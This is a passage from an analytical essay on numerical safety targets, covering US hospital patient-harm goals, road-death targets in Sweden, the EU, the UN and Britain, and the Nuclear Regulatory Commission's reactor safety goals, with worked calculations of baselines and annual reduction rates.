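| Pneumonia from ventilators | 25% | 0% |

A reliable count does not help much unless hospitals also know how to prevent the harm. For central-line infections, they had both. A laboratory can find bacteria in a blood sample, so doctors have less room to disagree about whether an infection exists, and hospitals could use the protocols that Leape and Berwick had described. Patient falls are easy enough to count, but the planners thought that hospitals could prevent only a quarter of them, and the number did not change.

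Ventilator pneumonia fits this explanation less well. The planners considered half of those cases preventable, as they did for central-line infections, but the measured number stayed at 38,000. Small samples may be part of the reason. AHRQ's chart reviewers examined between 18,000 and 33,000 Medicare patients a year. At the national rate for 2010, a sample of that size would contain only 10 to 20 central-line infections and 20 to 40 cases of ventilator pneumonia. The 72 percent fall in central-line infections is believable mainly because two other sources, hospitals' reports to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a nursing database, also showed a decline.

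The chart reviews showed a large fall in urinary infections, but the number that hospitals reported to the CDC under the CDC's definition did not decline. Even when hospitals are required to report a harm, the count still depends on how the harm is defined and who applies the definition.

The most important dispute is over pressure ulcers, because they accounted for 310,000 of the 798,000 conditions that hospitals avoided in 2014. Without that improvement, the overall fall would have been about 10 percent and the campaign would clearly have missed its target. *Quality Improvement Initiatives Need Rigorous Evaluation* (Averill, Hughes and colleagues, 2016) checked the reported fall in ulcers against hospitals' Medicare bills. Most of the researchers worked for 3M Health Information Systems. They found 21,993 severe hospital-acquired ulcers in 2010 and 22,513 in 2014, or 0.15 percent of patients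 in both years. If severe ulcers had fallen as much as AHRQ reported for ulcers of all kinds, there would have been about 16,800 in 2014.

Hospitals could lose money by reporting a severe ulcer that had developed on their wards, so if the bills were wrong, they should have shown too few ulcers and probably a misleading decline. The bills showed no decline, which strengthens Averill and colleagues' argument. They also objected that AHRQ had applied the rate among Medicare patients to everyone, although younger patients get far fewer ulcers. They calculated that correcting for age would cut the estimated rate for the whole population by almost half.

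But bills are a poor source for milder ulcers. Medicare bills for 2010 recorded about 105,000 hospital-acquired ulcers of all grades, while AHRQ's national estimate was more than ten times as high. Fornango and colleagues also reported a steady decline in all but the mildest ulcers at about 1,300 hospitals that voluntarily shared data with nursing databases. The most likely explanation is that moderate ulcers became less common and severe ones did not.

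If so, the estimate of lives saved is more doubtful than the harm rate. AHRQ credited the decline in pressure ulcers with about 22,400 of the 36,600 deaths avoided in 2014. It estimated this figure by multiplying the number of ulcers avoided by a fixed risk of death per ulcer, and it acknowledged that the result was less precise than the harm rate. A decline confined to the less dangerous ulcers would have saved far fewer people.

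AHRQ's indicator for drug reactions covered five groups of medicines, and drugs that lower blood sugar caused more than half of the reactions it recorded in 2014. In 2017 the World Health Organization set a goal, under the name Medication Without Harm, of halving severe medication harm within five years. The published totals from a count as elaborate as AHRQ's still could not have shown whether a country had met that goal, because they do not separate severe reactions from mild ones.

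### The 20 percent goal and its new baseline

In September 2016 the government set a second round of targets, asking a new set of hospital networks to reduce overall patient harm by 20 percent and readmissions by 12 percent from 2014 levels by 2019 (CMS, 2016). In the announcement, the hospitals' trade association referred to the "successful pursuit" of the first targets, which overstated the results for readmissions.

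The new harm target was better written than the old one because it covered all measured harm, so nobody had to assume what share was preventable. It was also more demanding, requiring a 20 percent reduction rather than 17.6 percent. According to AJMC, this meant going from 121 conditions per 1,000 discharges to 97, as measured at the time.

In 2018 AHRQ revised its method of calculating the national rate, and CMS (2018) explained that officials would measure progress toward the 2019 goal from a recalculated 2014 baseline. We can estimate the size of the change from CMS's projections. CMS expected that meeting the goal would avoid 1.8 million cases between 2015 and 2019, compared with no change from the 2014 rate. If harm fell steadily by four percentage points a year, the cases avoided each year would equal 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 percent of the 2014 total, or 60 percent altogether. That implies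 a 2014 total of about 3.0 million. The numbers of avoided cases that CMS reported for 2015 and 2016 imply nearly the same figure.

| Starting year and method | Hospital-acquired conditions in that year |
|---|---|
| 2010, estimated in 2011 from published research | 5.98 million |
| 2010, measured | 4.76 million |
| 2014, measured the same way | 3.96 million |
| 2014, revised method of 2018 | About 3.0 million (inferred) |

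The last two rows describe the same patients in the same hospitals. Part of the gap may come from a different count of discharges, but anyone who compared a new figure with the old baseline would see most or all of the promised 20 percent reduction even if no hospital had improved. AHRQ avoided that mistake by applying the new method to 2014 as well as to later years. After the revision, however, people who remembered the target of 97 per 1,000 could no longer use it to check the result.

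By 2017, harm had fallen 13 percent from the new baseline, according to AHRQ. The country was on track for the 20 percent target, since steady progress would have required a 12 percent reduction by then. AHRQ's *Declines in Hospital-Acquired Conditions* shows that drug reactions fell by 28 percent, but surgical infections rose by 8 percent and pressure ulcers by 6 percent.

AHRQ's series of scorecards ends there, two years before the deadline. The nearest substitute is a study by Eldridge and colleagues of adverse events from 2010 to 2019. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study confirms steady improvement of healthcare safety pre-COVID* reports that rates fell by 36 percent among heart attack patients and 39 percent among pneumonia patients. Among patients outside the study's four selected conditions and procedures, the unadjusted rate did not change, but the rate adjusted for differences between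 patients fell by 18 percent. These results make it plausible that hospitals met the 20 percent goal, but the study uses a different starting year and measure from the goal.

Harms outside the government's list probably fell much less than those on it. Harms on the list fell by 17 percent and then 13 percent, or about 28 percent in total between 2010 and 2017. If all harm to Medicare patients had fallen that much, the share of patients harmed would have dropped from 27 percent in 2008 to about 19 percent. HHS OIG found 25 percent in 2018, and its samples were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

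The next federal targets were smaller. Alliant Health's *HQIC Quality Leader Summit* (2024), a presentation from one of the nine contractors in a later hospital program, lists targets of a 9 percent reduction in all-cause harm and a 5 percent reduction in readmissions by 2024. Over three rounds, the readmissions target fell from 20 percent to 12 to 5. The programs had different baselines and covered different hospitals, so their targets are not strictly comparable, but officials seem to have learned how hard readmissions were to reduce.

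### Half of all harm by 2026

The most ambitious patient-safety target since 1999, a 50 percent reduction in harm to patients and staff by 2026, arose from the pandemic. In April 2023 AHRQ quietly launched what became the National Action Alliance for Patient and Workforce Safety, a group of federal agencies and private partners. Becker's Hospital Review's *AHRQ’s new patient safety alliance* calls the 50 percent reduction the alliance's overarching goal and traces it to recommendations from a subcommittee of AHRQ's National Advisory Council, a group of outside advisers. AHRQ's *Overview of the National Action Alliance for Patient and Workforce Safety* describes the alliance's vision as zero preventable harm, but gives no date.

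The goal has at least two versions. AHRQ's *Recommendations from the Subcommittee to Inform the National Action Alliance* applies the 50 percent target to hospitals and health systems that actively take part in a learning network, with a deadline of December 2026. Medical Laboratory Observer's *New dashboard to track progress toward 50 percent reduction* (2024) describes the goal as a cut in patient and workforce harm from its "pandemic-driven high" and doesn't mention participation. A few dozen participating hospitals could therefore meet the first version even if the country as a whole missed the second.

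Measuring from the pandemic peak makes a 50 percent reduction much easier to reach, because some of the harm would have disappeared anyway as wards emptied and staff returned. Without that decline, the goal would be close to impossible. The inspector general's reviewers judged 43 percent of the harm in 2018 preventable, so eliminating all preventable harm would still not halve the total.

In December 2024 the alliance launched a public dashboard that combines hospital safety data from four main sources. Nobody can judge the result until the figures for 2026 are complete, and even then the sources may disagree, as the chart reviews and the hospitals' own reports did about urinary infections. Unless the alliance chooses one indicator and one baseline beforehand, it will be able to choose them after seeing the figures.

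## Why are road-death targets missed and then set again?

Governments usually miss road-death targets because they promise to cut deaths faster than they have before, and because the body that sets the target often does not control speed limits, policing or road budgets. They set new targets because people still die in crashes and each new decade is a chance to start again.

Counting road deaths is much less of a problem than counting preventable deaths was in medicine. EU figures include anyone who dies within 30 days of a crash, and no doctor has to judge whether the death was preventable. Dutch police records miss around 10 to 15 percent of road deaths, according to the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*, but if the share missed stays the same from year to year, it does not affect the percentage fall.

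Road targets also rarely follow a single alarm. Crashes killed about 53 people a day in the EU in 2025, mostly one or two at a time, so the public seldom learns of the danger all at once. Officials tend to set a new target when the old one expires.

### Sweden's zero, and the number 270

In January 1995 Sweden's infrastructure minister, Ines Uusmann, visited the national road administration and asked what the country's long-term target for road deaths should be. Claes Tingvall, the agency's new director of traffic safety, answered "Zero!" and remembers the room going quiet.

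In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a national policy with the long-term aim that nobody should die or be seriously injured in traffic. Road users have to obey the rules, but the people who design the road system bear the final responsibility, even for whether drivers obey. According to the ITF, an intergovernmental body that studies transport policy, participants in the Swedish debate concluded that no other target could be ethical. Politicians in many other countries were wary of a goal that the public and the media might find implausible.

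The goal of zero road deaths had no deadline, so no one could use it to judge progress in a given year. In 1998 the Swedish parliament therefore added an interim target of halving the 1996 death toll to no more than 270 in 2007, according to *Management by Objectives*, a page from the Swedish transport agency, Trafikverket. Sweden missed that target. Between 2005 and 2007 crashes killed about 460 people a year, only about 15 percent fewer than in 1996.

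An independent evaluation concluded that Sweden missed its target of 270 road deaths mainly because there were too few effective measures. According to the Swedish Road Administration's *Management by objectives for road safety work* (2008), parliament set the target without consulting the other organizations that would have to act on it or getting their commitment. Only the Road Administration treated it as its own goal. The number also gave the others little guidance, since a town council could not tell from it whether to rebuild a crossing or lower a speed limit. The Road Administration checked progress every year, but it did not give the results enough prominence, and a concentrated effort began too late.

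For the next target, the agency worked with the police, local authorities, an insurance company, Toyota's Swedish subsidiary and the associations of hauliers, bus companies and taxi firms. They started from the EU's ambition of halving deaths in ten years. They chose 2020 partly to match the EU's expected deadline and partly because Volvo wanted nobody to be killed or injured in a new Volvo by then. Planners then worked out whether Sweden could halve deaths by 2020. For each of about a dozen conditions on the roads, they estimated how many deaths an improvement would prevent each year. Berg, Strandroth and Lekander describe the calculation in *Monitoring performance indicators in order to reach Sweden's new road safety target*.

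| Condition | Starting level | Goal for 2020 | Fewer deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cars with the top safety rating | 60% | 100% | 90 |
| Traffic within the speed limit on state roads | 43% | 80% | 88 |
| Traffic on fast rural roads that has a barrier or gap between directions | 52% | 75% | 50 |
| Seat-belt use | 96% | 99% | 40 |
| Traffic with a sober driver | 99.76% | 99.9% | 30 |
| Cyclists wearing helmets | 25% | 70% | 10 |

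With the remaining measures, the savings added up to 424 deaths a year. But the measures overlap, because some fatal crashes could be prevented by either sobriety or a lower speed. The planners multiplied the total by 0.6 to allow for this, which left 254. They subtracted 254 from 460 to get 206 and recommended a limit of 220, which parliament adopted in 2009. Parliament also set a target of 25 percent fewer serious injuries, but Berg and colleagues write that "no calculations were made in order to obtain this number."

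Sweden met its target of 220 road deaths in 2020. The pandemic reduced traffic that year, but Sweden had almost reached the target in 2019, when its rate of 22 deaths per million people works out to roughly 225 deaths. The new system of goals and yearly conferences may have helped, and so may the car industry. The largest single reduction in deaths in the plan came from safer new cars, many of which Swedes would have bought anyway.

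Whether Sweden succeeded also depends on which target one uses. The EU wanted to halve road deaths between 2010 and 2020, which for Sweden meant no more than 133 deaths, according to an ITF review of Swedish policy. Sweden missed that target badly in the same year it met its own.

### Three halvings in the European Union

The EU has three times promised to halve road deaths, by 2010, by 2020 and by 2030. Deaths had fallen steeply by 2010, but not by half. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels group that campaigns for safer roads, put "100,000 Fewer Deaths Since 2001" in the title of its report on the outcome. A total of lives saved over a decade gives a very different impression from saying that the EU missed its target. *Effectiveness of Targets for Road Safety* (2020), a study by the consultancy WSP for the British transport department, even refers to the "success of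 the previous target".

The EU then agreed to halve deaths again by 2020. According to WSP, it did so without detailed analysis of how many lives each measure would save. Deaths in the member states fell by an average of 23.7 percent between 2010 and 2019, but steady progress toward the target would have required a fall of about 46 percent. To meet the target, deaths would have had to fall by about a third in 2020 alone. They fell by less than that, even though the pandemic reduced traffic.

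In 2018 the EU set its third target, to halve deaths by 2030 and come close to zero by 2050. Officials chose 2019 as the baseline only afterwards, according to a footnote in the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of the EU Road Safety Policy Framework* (2026). A baseline of 2020, the year of the lockdowns, would have made the target harder to meet.

When officials measure a new target from the current number of deaths, countries no longer have to make up the earlier shortfall. Suppose crashes in the EU killed 100 people in 2010. Halving deaths by 2020 and again by 2030 would have left 25. On the same scale, deaths had fallen only to about 76 by 2019, so halving them from there leaves 38 in 2030. That is lower than the 50 promised for 2020, so the EU did more than postpone the old target, but it gave up about half of the further reduction that a second halving would have brought.

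### What 4.6 percent a year would achieve

The EU had 22,823 road deaths in 2019, according to Italian government statistics in EconoTimes' *EU Road Deaths Fell 2.4% in 2025, Istat's July Tally Shows* (2026), so the target for 2030 is about 11,400. If deaths fall by the same proportion *r* every year for 11 years, then:

(1 − *r*)¹¹ = 0.5, so *r* ≈ 6.1%

After six years on that path, deaths would have been 31 percent below the baseline. ETSC's *A two-speed Europe on road safety* (2026) uses the same figures. The European Commission's *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths* (2026) gives a final count of 19,350 for 2025, only 15 percent below the baseline. Deaths would have to fall by about 10 percent every year to reach 11,400, half the baseline, in five years. They have fallen by an average of 2.7 percent a year since 2019, and at that pace the EU would reach 11,400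 in about 2044.

The Commission's mid-point report, however, states that the EU needs an annual reduction of 4.6 percent. The figure probably comes from dividing 50 percent by 11 years, which gives 4.5. It is roughly right if it means 4.5 percent of the 2019 total, or about 1,040 fewer deaths every year. But people usually read an annual percentage as a share of the previous year's deaths, and reducing each year's deaths by 4.6 percent from the year before would miss the target.

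| Path from 2019 | Deaths in 2025 | Deaths in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1% fewer than the year before | 15,600 | 11,400 |
| 4.5% of the 2019 total removed each year | 16,600 | 11,400 |
| 4.6% fewer than the year before | 17,200 | 13,600 |
| Actual pace so far, continued to 2030 | 19,350 | 16,900 |

After road deaths fell by 2 percent in 2024, the EU needed to cut them by almost 9 percent a year, more than four times as fast, because it had already fallen behind. The Commission instead compared the 2 percent, which is a share of the previous year's deaths, with the 4.6 percent requirement. That comparison suggests that the EU needed to go only a little more than twice as fast. The 4.6 percent was calculated once from the baseline, so it does not rise when progress is too slow.

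Equal yearly steps also leave the hardest cuts until last. Removing 1,040 deaths a year means a cut of 4.5 percent in the first year but more than 8 percent in the last, when far fewer deaths remain. ETSC's *New EU figures show 3% dip in road deaths* (March 2026) repeated the mistaken 4.6 percent figure, and ETSC switched to 6.1 percent in June.

### Why the EU is behind

The Commission called the 2 percent fall in 2024 "a significant achievement", given the growth in vehicles per person and distance driven. In its reply to the mid-point report, ETSC (2026) rejects traffic growth as an excuse. Traffic in Europe has grown since the 1970s while deaths have fallen, often steeply. Over the past decade, people in Lithuania, Latvia and Denmark drove farther, yet deaths there fell by more than the EU average. In France and Italy, the distance driven rose by only 1 percent, and deaths fell by just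 6 and 10 percent respectively. ETSC is a campaign group with an interest in blaming governments, but traffic growth does not easily explain these differences. ETSC concedes that the distance figures exclude walking and cycling, and that progress for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists has largely stalled.

The EU also knows what kills people on its roads. The Commission estimates that excessive or inappropriate speed directly causes about 30 percent of fatal crashes and that about a quarter of deaths involve alcohol. More than a quarter of car occupants killed were not wearing a seat belt. Swedish planners could quantify measures against all three nearly two decades ago.

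According to the Commission, governments lack police officers, speed cameras, qualified local staff, dedicated budgets and consistent political will. Some of the public also resists, and in places people have set fire to speed cameras. In Downs's terms, the public has discovered the cost of progress, and most drivers benefit from the present arrangements.

National and local authorities do most of the daily work on road safety, so the EU can set a target that it has few means of meeting. It does have power over vehicle rules, but ETSC complains that these are getting weaker. Proposals would freeze safety requirements for a class of small electric cars for ten years and exempt electric vans from speed limiters. In December 2026 the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on vehicle inspections that left out annual checks for older cars, according to ETSC's *EU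 drops annual checks for older cars in vehicle inspection deal* (2026).

Countries differ widely from the EU average. Poland cut deaths by 43 percent between 2019 and 2025, and Denmark by 32 percent. The Commission considered seven countries on track to halve deaths by 2030 based on 2024 data, and five based on preliminary 2025 data. Only Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark and Poland were on both lists. Some of the changes are probably due to chance. Malta, which dropped off the list, is so small that a few crashes can change its percentage considerably.

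A country can also be on track to meet its target while its roads remain dangerous. The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths fell 3% in 2025 but stark gaps remain* (2026) reports that Bulgaria had the highest death rate in the EU that year, at 71 per million people, while Sweden had the lowest, at 19. Bulgaria is on the Commission's list of countries on track, but Sweden is not. A percentage target is easier to meet for countries that start with a high death rate, because they still have easy improvements to make. A country that has already divided its fast roads and persuaded 96 percent of people to wear seat belts has to find other ways to reduce deaths.

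### Halving the world's deaths, and ending a city's

The United Nations began more cautiously. In 2010 the General Assembly declared a decade of action on road safety for 2011 to 2020, which aimed only to level off the number of deaths expected worldwide and then lower it (Wallbank, Helman and But, 2021, *How many road deaths is too many?*). In 2015 the UN replaced this aim, in its Sustainable Development Goals, with a promise to halve deaths and injuries worldwide by 2020. Halving deaths in five years requires a fall of 13 percent a year, which is faster than any in the EU's record. The world missed this target by a wide margin, and the UN declared a second decade of action, with a new promise to halve deaths by 2030.

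A global promise of this kind is a *top-down* target, which means that someone chooses the number first and looks for measures to meet it later. To set a *bottom-up* target, planners add up the expected effects of particular measures, as Sweden's did. PIARC's *Road Safety Manual*, a guide from the world association of road authorities, notes that poorer countries often adopt the UN's 50 percent target because they have little other evidence to start from. It warns that the results can be disappointing in the short and medium term.

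Some cities have gone further than Sweden by setting a date for reaching zero deaths. San Francisco promised in 2014 to end traffic deaths by 2024, and Los Angeles promised in 2015 to end them by 2025. Both missed by a wide margin. London's deadline is 2041. Sweden's parliament could treat zero as a long-term goal and set a separate target for the next decade. A city that promises zero within ten years uses the long-term goal as its ten-year target, so it fails even if it reduces deaths by 80 percent.

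### Britain drops its targets and brings them back

In 1987 the British government promised to reduce road casualties by a third by 2000, compared with the average for 1981 to 1985. In its *Eleventh Report*, the House of Commons Select Committee on Transport judged that the country had exceeded this target, because deaths fell by 39 percent and serious injuries by 45 percent, but added that the number of slight injuries had not changed. The target covered all casualties, most of which are slight, so the total cannot have fallen by anywhere near a third. Britain seems to have missed its target, although it did achieve the more important reductions in deaths and serious injuries.

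The next targets, set in 2000, specified reductions in deaths and serious injuries. By 2010 Britain had 48 percent fewer people killed or seriously injured on its roads than in the mid-1990s, against a target of 40 percent. Among children the reduction was 64 percent, against a target of 50 percent.

The government then stopped setting national targets. The Department for Transport's *Strategic Framework for Road Safety* (2011) argued that local authorities did not need "further central persuasion" that road safety mattered, and that national targets would constrain local priorities. Instead of a target, it gave a projection that deaths could fall by 37 percent, to 1,770 in 2020, which it called "neither a target nor a hard forecast".

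The projected 37% fall was less ambitious than it looked because it was measured from the 2005 to 2009 average of about 2,800 deaths a year. By 2010, before the document appeared, deaths had already fallen 34% from that average, to 1,850. Achieving the remaining fall of 80 deaths over a decade would have required a reduction of less than half a percent a year.

WSP found that British deaths rose by 1 percent between 2010 and 2019, according to provisional figures, after decades of decline. Over the same period, Britain went from second to fifth place among European countries for deaths per million people. It is unclear how much the decision to drop the targets contributed. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland kept targets of their own. The recession had reduced traffic before 2010, and traffic grew again from 2014. Deaths also rose in the Netherlands, which had a national target throughout.

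In January 2026 the government brought the targets back in what it called the first road safety strategy in more than a decade (UK government, 2026). The Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* sets targets for 2035 of 65 percent fewer people killed or seriously injured, and 70 percent fewer children, compared with 2022 to 2024. Counting from 2023, the main target requires a fall of about 8.4 percent a year. The same measure fell by about 4.6 percent a year during the successful round of targets that ended in 2010.

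### Do targets reduce deaths?

Much of the early research comes from the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik. In the 1980s, some Norwegian counties set numerical road safety targets and others stated only general aims. Elvik found that accidents per kilometer driven fell more in the counties with numerical targets, and most in those with very ambitious ones. But results were also related to how much a county spent on safety. A county council that cares about road deaths may well set a hard target, spend more and do other things a researcher cannot observe.

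Later studies compared countries. In *Association between setting quantified road safety targets and road fatality reduction*, Wong, Sze and colleagues (2006) examined 14 countries that set targets between 1981 and 1999. They compared the change in deaths after each country set its target with the change in a group of countries without one. Suppose deaths fell from 3,000 to 2,400 in a country with a target, a ratio of 0.8, and from 10,000 to 9,000 in its comparison group, a ratio of 0.9. Dividing 0.8 by 0.9 gives 0.89, so the country had 11 percent fewer deaths than if they had fallen at the comparison group's rate.

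The method works only if the comparison countries had been following a similar trend, and Wong and colleagues used a test to choose them. They estimated an average reduction of 17.4 percent across nine countries. Allsop, Sze and Wong later found an error in the test. Correcting it, in *An update on the association between setting quantified road safety targets* (2011), changed some comparison groups and lowered the estimate to 10.4 percent. They maintained that the main message still held. That is fair for the direction of the effect, but its size is imprecise, since changing the comparison countries cut the estimate by two-fifths.

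Elvik's own international study, from 2001, found a smaller difference. Countries with targets did 5.6 percent better over about seven and a half years, or less than 1 percent a year. WSP counts this among the "strong evidence" for targets, but Elvik called the study inconclusive because the data did not allow a rigorous enough comparison.

WSP also found that after 2010, deaths fell by 23 percent in countries with a target and by 12 percent in countries without one, although the two groups had done about equally well before. But the group without targets contained only four countries, which WSP lists as Britain, Switzerland, Israel and Canada, and they had little in common. One of them, Switzerland, achieved one of the largest reductions in Europe after tightening its rules on drink-driving and speeding. A better comparison may no longer be possible, because by 2018 more than a hundred countries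 had targets.

All these studies have difficulty isolating the effect of a target, because governments already determined to reduce deaths are more likely to set one. Governments also adopt targets as part of a strategy that includes new cameras, laws and road improvements, and national statistics cannot separate the target's effect from the effects of these measures. Wong and Sze acknowledge in *Is the effect of quantified road safety targets sustainable* that targets may not themselves be responsible for the fall in deaths, but they consider them a useful measure of a government's commitment.

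The EU offers a rough way around the problem, because its members received the same 50 percent target whether or not they were committed to it. Between 2019 and 2025 deaths fell by 43 percent in Poland. The Commission's mid-point report, which used data for 2024, found only marginal improvements since 2019 in France, Italy and the Netherlands, and increases in some countries, including Ireland and Estonia. All of them might have done worse without the target, but the variation suggests that differences between countries matter much more than the target does. A reasonable guess is that a target helps somewhat when a government already means to act, perhaps by the 10 percent that Allsop and his colleagues estimated or less, and does very little otherwise.

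### Is it better to miss a hard target than to meet an easy one?

Countries meet easy targets more often. In *The Likelihood of Achieving Quantified Road Safety Targets*, Sze, Wong and Lee examined 55 targets that 29 countries set between 1981 and 2009, and counted 25 as achieved. Countries met 68 percent of the targets that required a fall of less than 4.5 percent a year, but only 22 percent of the steeper ones. The length of time a country gave itself made no clear difference.

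To halve deaths in ten years, a country must cut them by 6.7 percent a year, which is well within the range of rates at which most countries miss their targets. Of the 15 targets on the list to cut deaths by half or more, Sze and colleagues counted five as achieved, including two that were not yet due but were on course in 2012. Sweden appears three times, with targets for 2000, 2007 and 2020, and it missed the first two.

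But some of the 25 successes are not worth much. Norway met a target that only required deaths in 1993 to be no higher than in the mid-1980s. (Some US states have more recently set targets that allow deaths to rise.) The list also includes Britain's 37 percent projection as an achieved target, although the government had said it was not a target and most of the fall had come before publication.

The number of targets met and missed is a poor guide to lives saved. A country with 1,000 road deaths a year that aims for a 10 percent reduction and achieves it prevents 100 deaths a year. Another country with 1,000 deaths that aims for 50 percent but achieves 30 misses its target, yet prevents 300. Scoring each country by the share of its target that it achieved would still rank the second lower, at 60 percent compared with 100 percent for the first.

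In 2018, Britain had 35 percent fewer road deaths than in the baseline years, just short of its modest projection of 37 percent, but it had made no progress since 2010. The EU as a whole was clearly going to miss its target of halving road deaths, but had reduced them by nearly a quarter. If Britain had matched that reduction, about 440 fewer people would have died on its roads in 2019.

The comparison supports the defenders of ambitious targets only if the ambition caused some of the extra reduction. The best evidence that it can comes from Elvik's Norwegian counties, though the counties' spending may explain part of that result. WSP also warns that a target should be achievable so that people keep their confidence in the system, and that the benefits of a target that is too ambitious or lacks resources will quickly disappear. For example, a police chief who has seen two targets for halving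 deaths missed has little reason to reorganize the traffic division for a third.

Sweden's experience suggests that how a target is followed up matters as well as how hard it is. Both of the country's targets were to halve road deaths. The second had a deadline of 13 years instead of 11, which made it a little easier, but it also came with a list of what had to change on the roads and a yearly meeting where the police, the car industry and the municipalities had to look at the results.

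## What happened to safety goals in nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry?

The US airline industry fell just short of its ten-year safety goal by one official estimate and exceeded it by another. American factories met their goal for toxic chemicals a year early, though some of the reduction came before the program began. The nuclear goal had no deadline, and its limit was so low that nobody could check it by counting deaths. Unlike most road-death targets, all three goals followed disasters that the public learned about immediately.

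### One death in two million

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened the country. A 1975 federal study had estimated the risk of reactor accidents, but regulators had never adopted a number for how much risk was acceptable. By May, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had recommended numerical safety goals. The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes what happened next.

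The NRC took seven years to settle on its numbers. It published a draft in 1982, tested a revised version for two years from 1983, and adopted the final policy in August 1986. The policy has two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of dying promptly in an accident. For people living within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of dying of cancer.

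To turn these percentages into probabilities, we need the background risks. Accidents of all kinds kill roughly five in 10,000 Americans a year, and cancer kills roughly two in 1,000. Multiplying each by 0.001 gives the limits that engineers now use:

Prompt death: 5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or one in 2 million

Cancer death: 2 × 10⁻³ × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or one in 500,000

If 2,000 people live within a mile of a plant, the first limit allows one prompt death every thousand years. If 50,000 live within ten miles, the second allows one extra cancer death every ten years, which no doctor or statistician could pick out from the about 1,000 other cancer deaths among them in that time.

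The commission chose 0.1 percent because it expected that people living near a plant would then have no special reason to worry. It added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant. The final version made the cancer objective stricter by averaging the risk over everyone within ten miles of a plant. The 1983 version had averaged it over everyone within 50 miles, most of whom live too far away to receive much radiation.

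Another change weakened the goals. The advisory committee's first proposal, in 1980, gave two numbers for each risk, a goal and a higher limit above which a plant would be unacceptable. The 1986 policy has only one number for each risk, sets no date for meeting it, and requires nothing of a plant that exceeds it. In a 2000 paper, NRC staff wrote that the policy "was not a regulation", although it had influenced many of the agency's decisions. In the same year, the NRC published a vote in which a commissioner approved describing the goals both as a definition of "safe enough" and as "aspirational" guidance for new rules (NRC, 2000). It is harder to justify running a plant that is not "safe enough" than one that falls short of an aspiration.

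### From deaths to damaged cores

Because these deaths are too rare to count, engineers calculate their probability using *probabilistic risk assessment*. They list the events that could start an accident, work out what would have to fail next, and multiply the probabilities.

Suppose storms cut off a plant's outside power once every 20 years. The chance that all its emergency generators then fail is one in 1,000, and the chance that operators cannot restore power before the fuel overheats is one in five. This sequence would damage the core with a probability of 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years. The plant's *core damage frequency* is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences the engineers have thought of.

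To calculate the risk of death from core damage, engineers also have to estimate whether the containment building will hold, how much radioactive material will escape, which way the wind will blow and how fast people will leave. Each estimate adds uncertainty. In 1996 the advisory committee called it impractical to rely only on the health objectives when judging individual plants, and the NRC began to use two surrogate measures based on earlier stages of an accident. These are core damage frequency, with a guideline of one in 10,000 a year, and *large early release frequency*, with a guideline of one in 100,000 a year. A large early release is one that could cause prompt health effects because it happens before people nearby have time to evacuate.

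EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, describes core damage as the surrogate for cancer deaths and early release as the surrogate for prompt deaths. Dividing each health limit by its surrogate guideline shows the assumptions behind this. The early-release guideline keeps prompt deaths within the health limit if a release would kill no more than one in 20 people within a mile, since 10⁻⁵ × 1/20 = 5 × 10⁻⁷. The core-damage guideline keeps cancer deaths within the limit if core damage would cause fatal cancer in no more than one in 50 people within ten miles. The first assumption might be wrong at a plant with only one narrow road out.

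The surrogates affect decisions more than the objectives they stand for. If a plant's core damage frequency is above one in 10,000, the NRC expects its owner to propose only license changes that reduce the risk or leave it unchanged. The core-damage guideline therefore works as a threshold, even though the commission included it in the 1983 version of the policy and dropped it from the final 1986 version.

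| Quantity | Guideline per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt death, average person within a mile | 1 in 2 million | In the 1986 policy, as 0.1% of other risks |
| Cancer death, average person within ten miles | 1 in 500,000 | In the 1986 policy, as 0.1% of other risks |
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | In the 1983 version, omitted in 1986, later used in guidance |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 | Used in guidance since the late 1990s |
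| Large release | 1 in 1 million | Proposed in 1986, never defined in numbers |

### The one-in-a-million guideline

The last row of the table began as a proposal in the 1986 policy, "for further staff examination", that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. The policy did not define a large release, and the NRC's staff spent much of the next seven years trying to do so.

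In 1989 the NRC staff proposed defining a large release as one that could kill someone outside the plant. Whether a release can do that depends on who lives nearby, and in 1990 the NRC commissioners asked for a definition based on the release itself. They accepted that the large release guideline was stricter than the health objectives, but believed the difference was within a factor of ten. That December, *Formulation of a Large Release Definition and Supporting Rationale* (Taylor, 1990) recommended defining a large release by an amount of radioactivity, which the staff would work out later.

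They never settled on an amount. By 1992 they were instead describing the accident as one with severe core damage, a breach in the reactor's cooling system, and a containment building that fails early or lets radioactive material bypass it. Ward, the advisory committee's chairman, wrote that the committee agreed to try this approach.

In 1993 the staff reported that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. For example, suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, and a release just large enough to count kills one of them. If that happens once in a million years, the average resident's risk is one in a billion a year, 500 times lower than the health objective allows. The staff asked to stop work on the definition, the advisory committee agreed, and the commissioners approved the request in June.

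General Electric still claimed in the 1990s that a new reactor design met the guideline. The company did not define a large release, but showed that the dose would stay below a level that nobody could call large. NRC staff kept using large release frequency to review new designs, and in 2012 the commissioners decided that a new plant should switch to the early-release measure by the time it first loads fuel.

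Callan (1998), in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, asked the commissioners to consider updating the policy to match current practice. In 2000 the staff proposed deleting the one-in-a-million guideline and adding the two surrogates. The commissioners agreed to add the surrogates, but in 2001 they declined to issue the staff's new text and said they would prefer a more thorough revision later. That revision never came, so the 1986 statement still includes a guideline that the agency found impractical to define and omits the two surrogates that the agency uses.

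### What a risk assessment can establish

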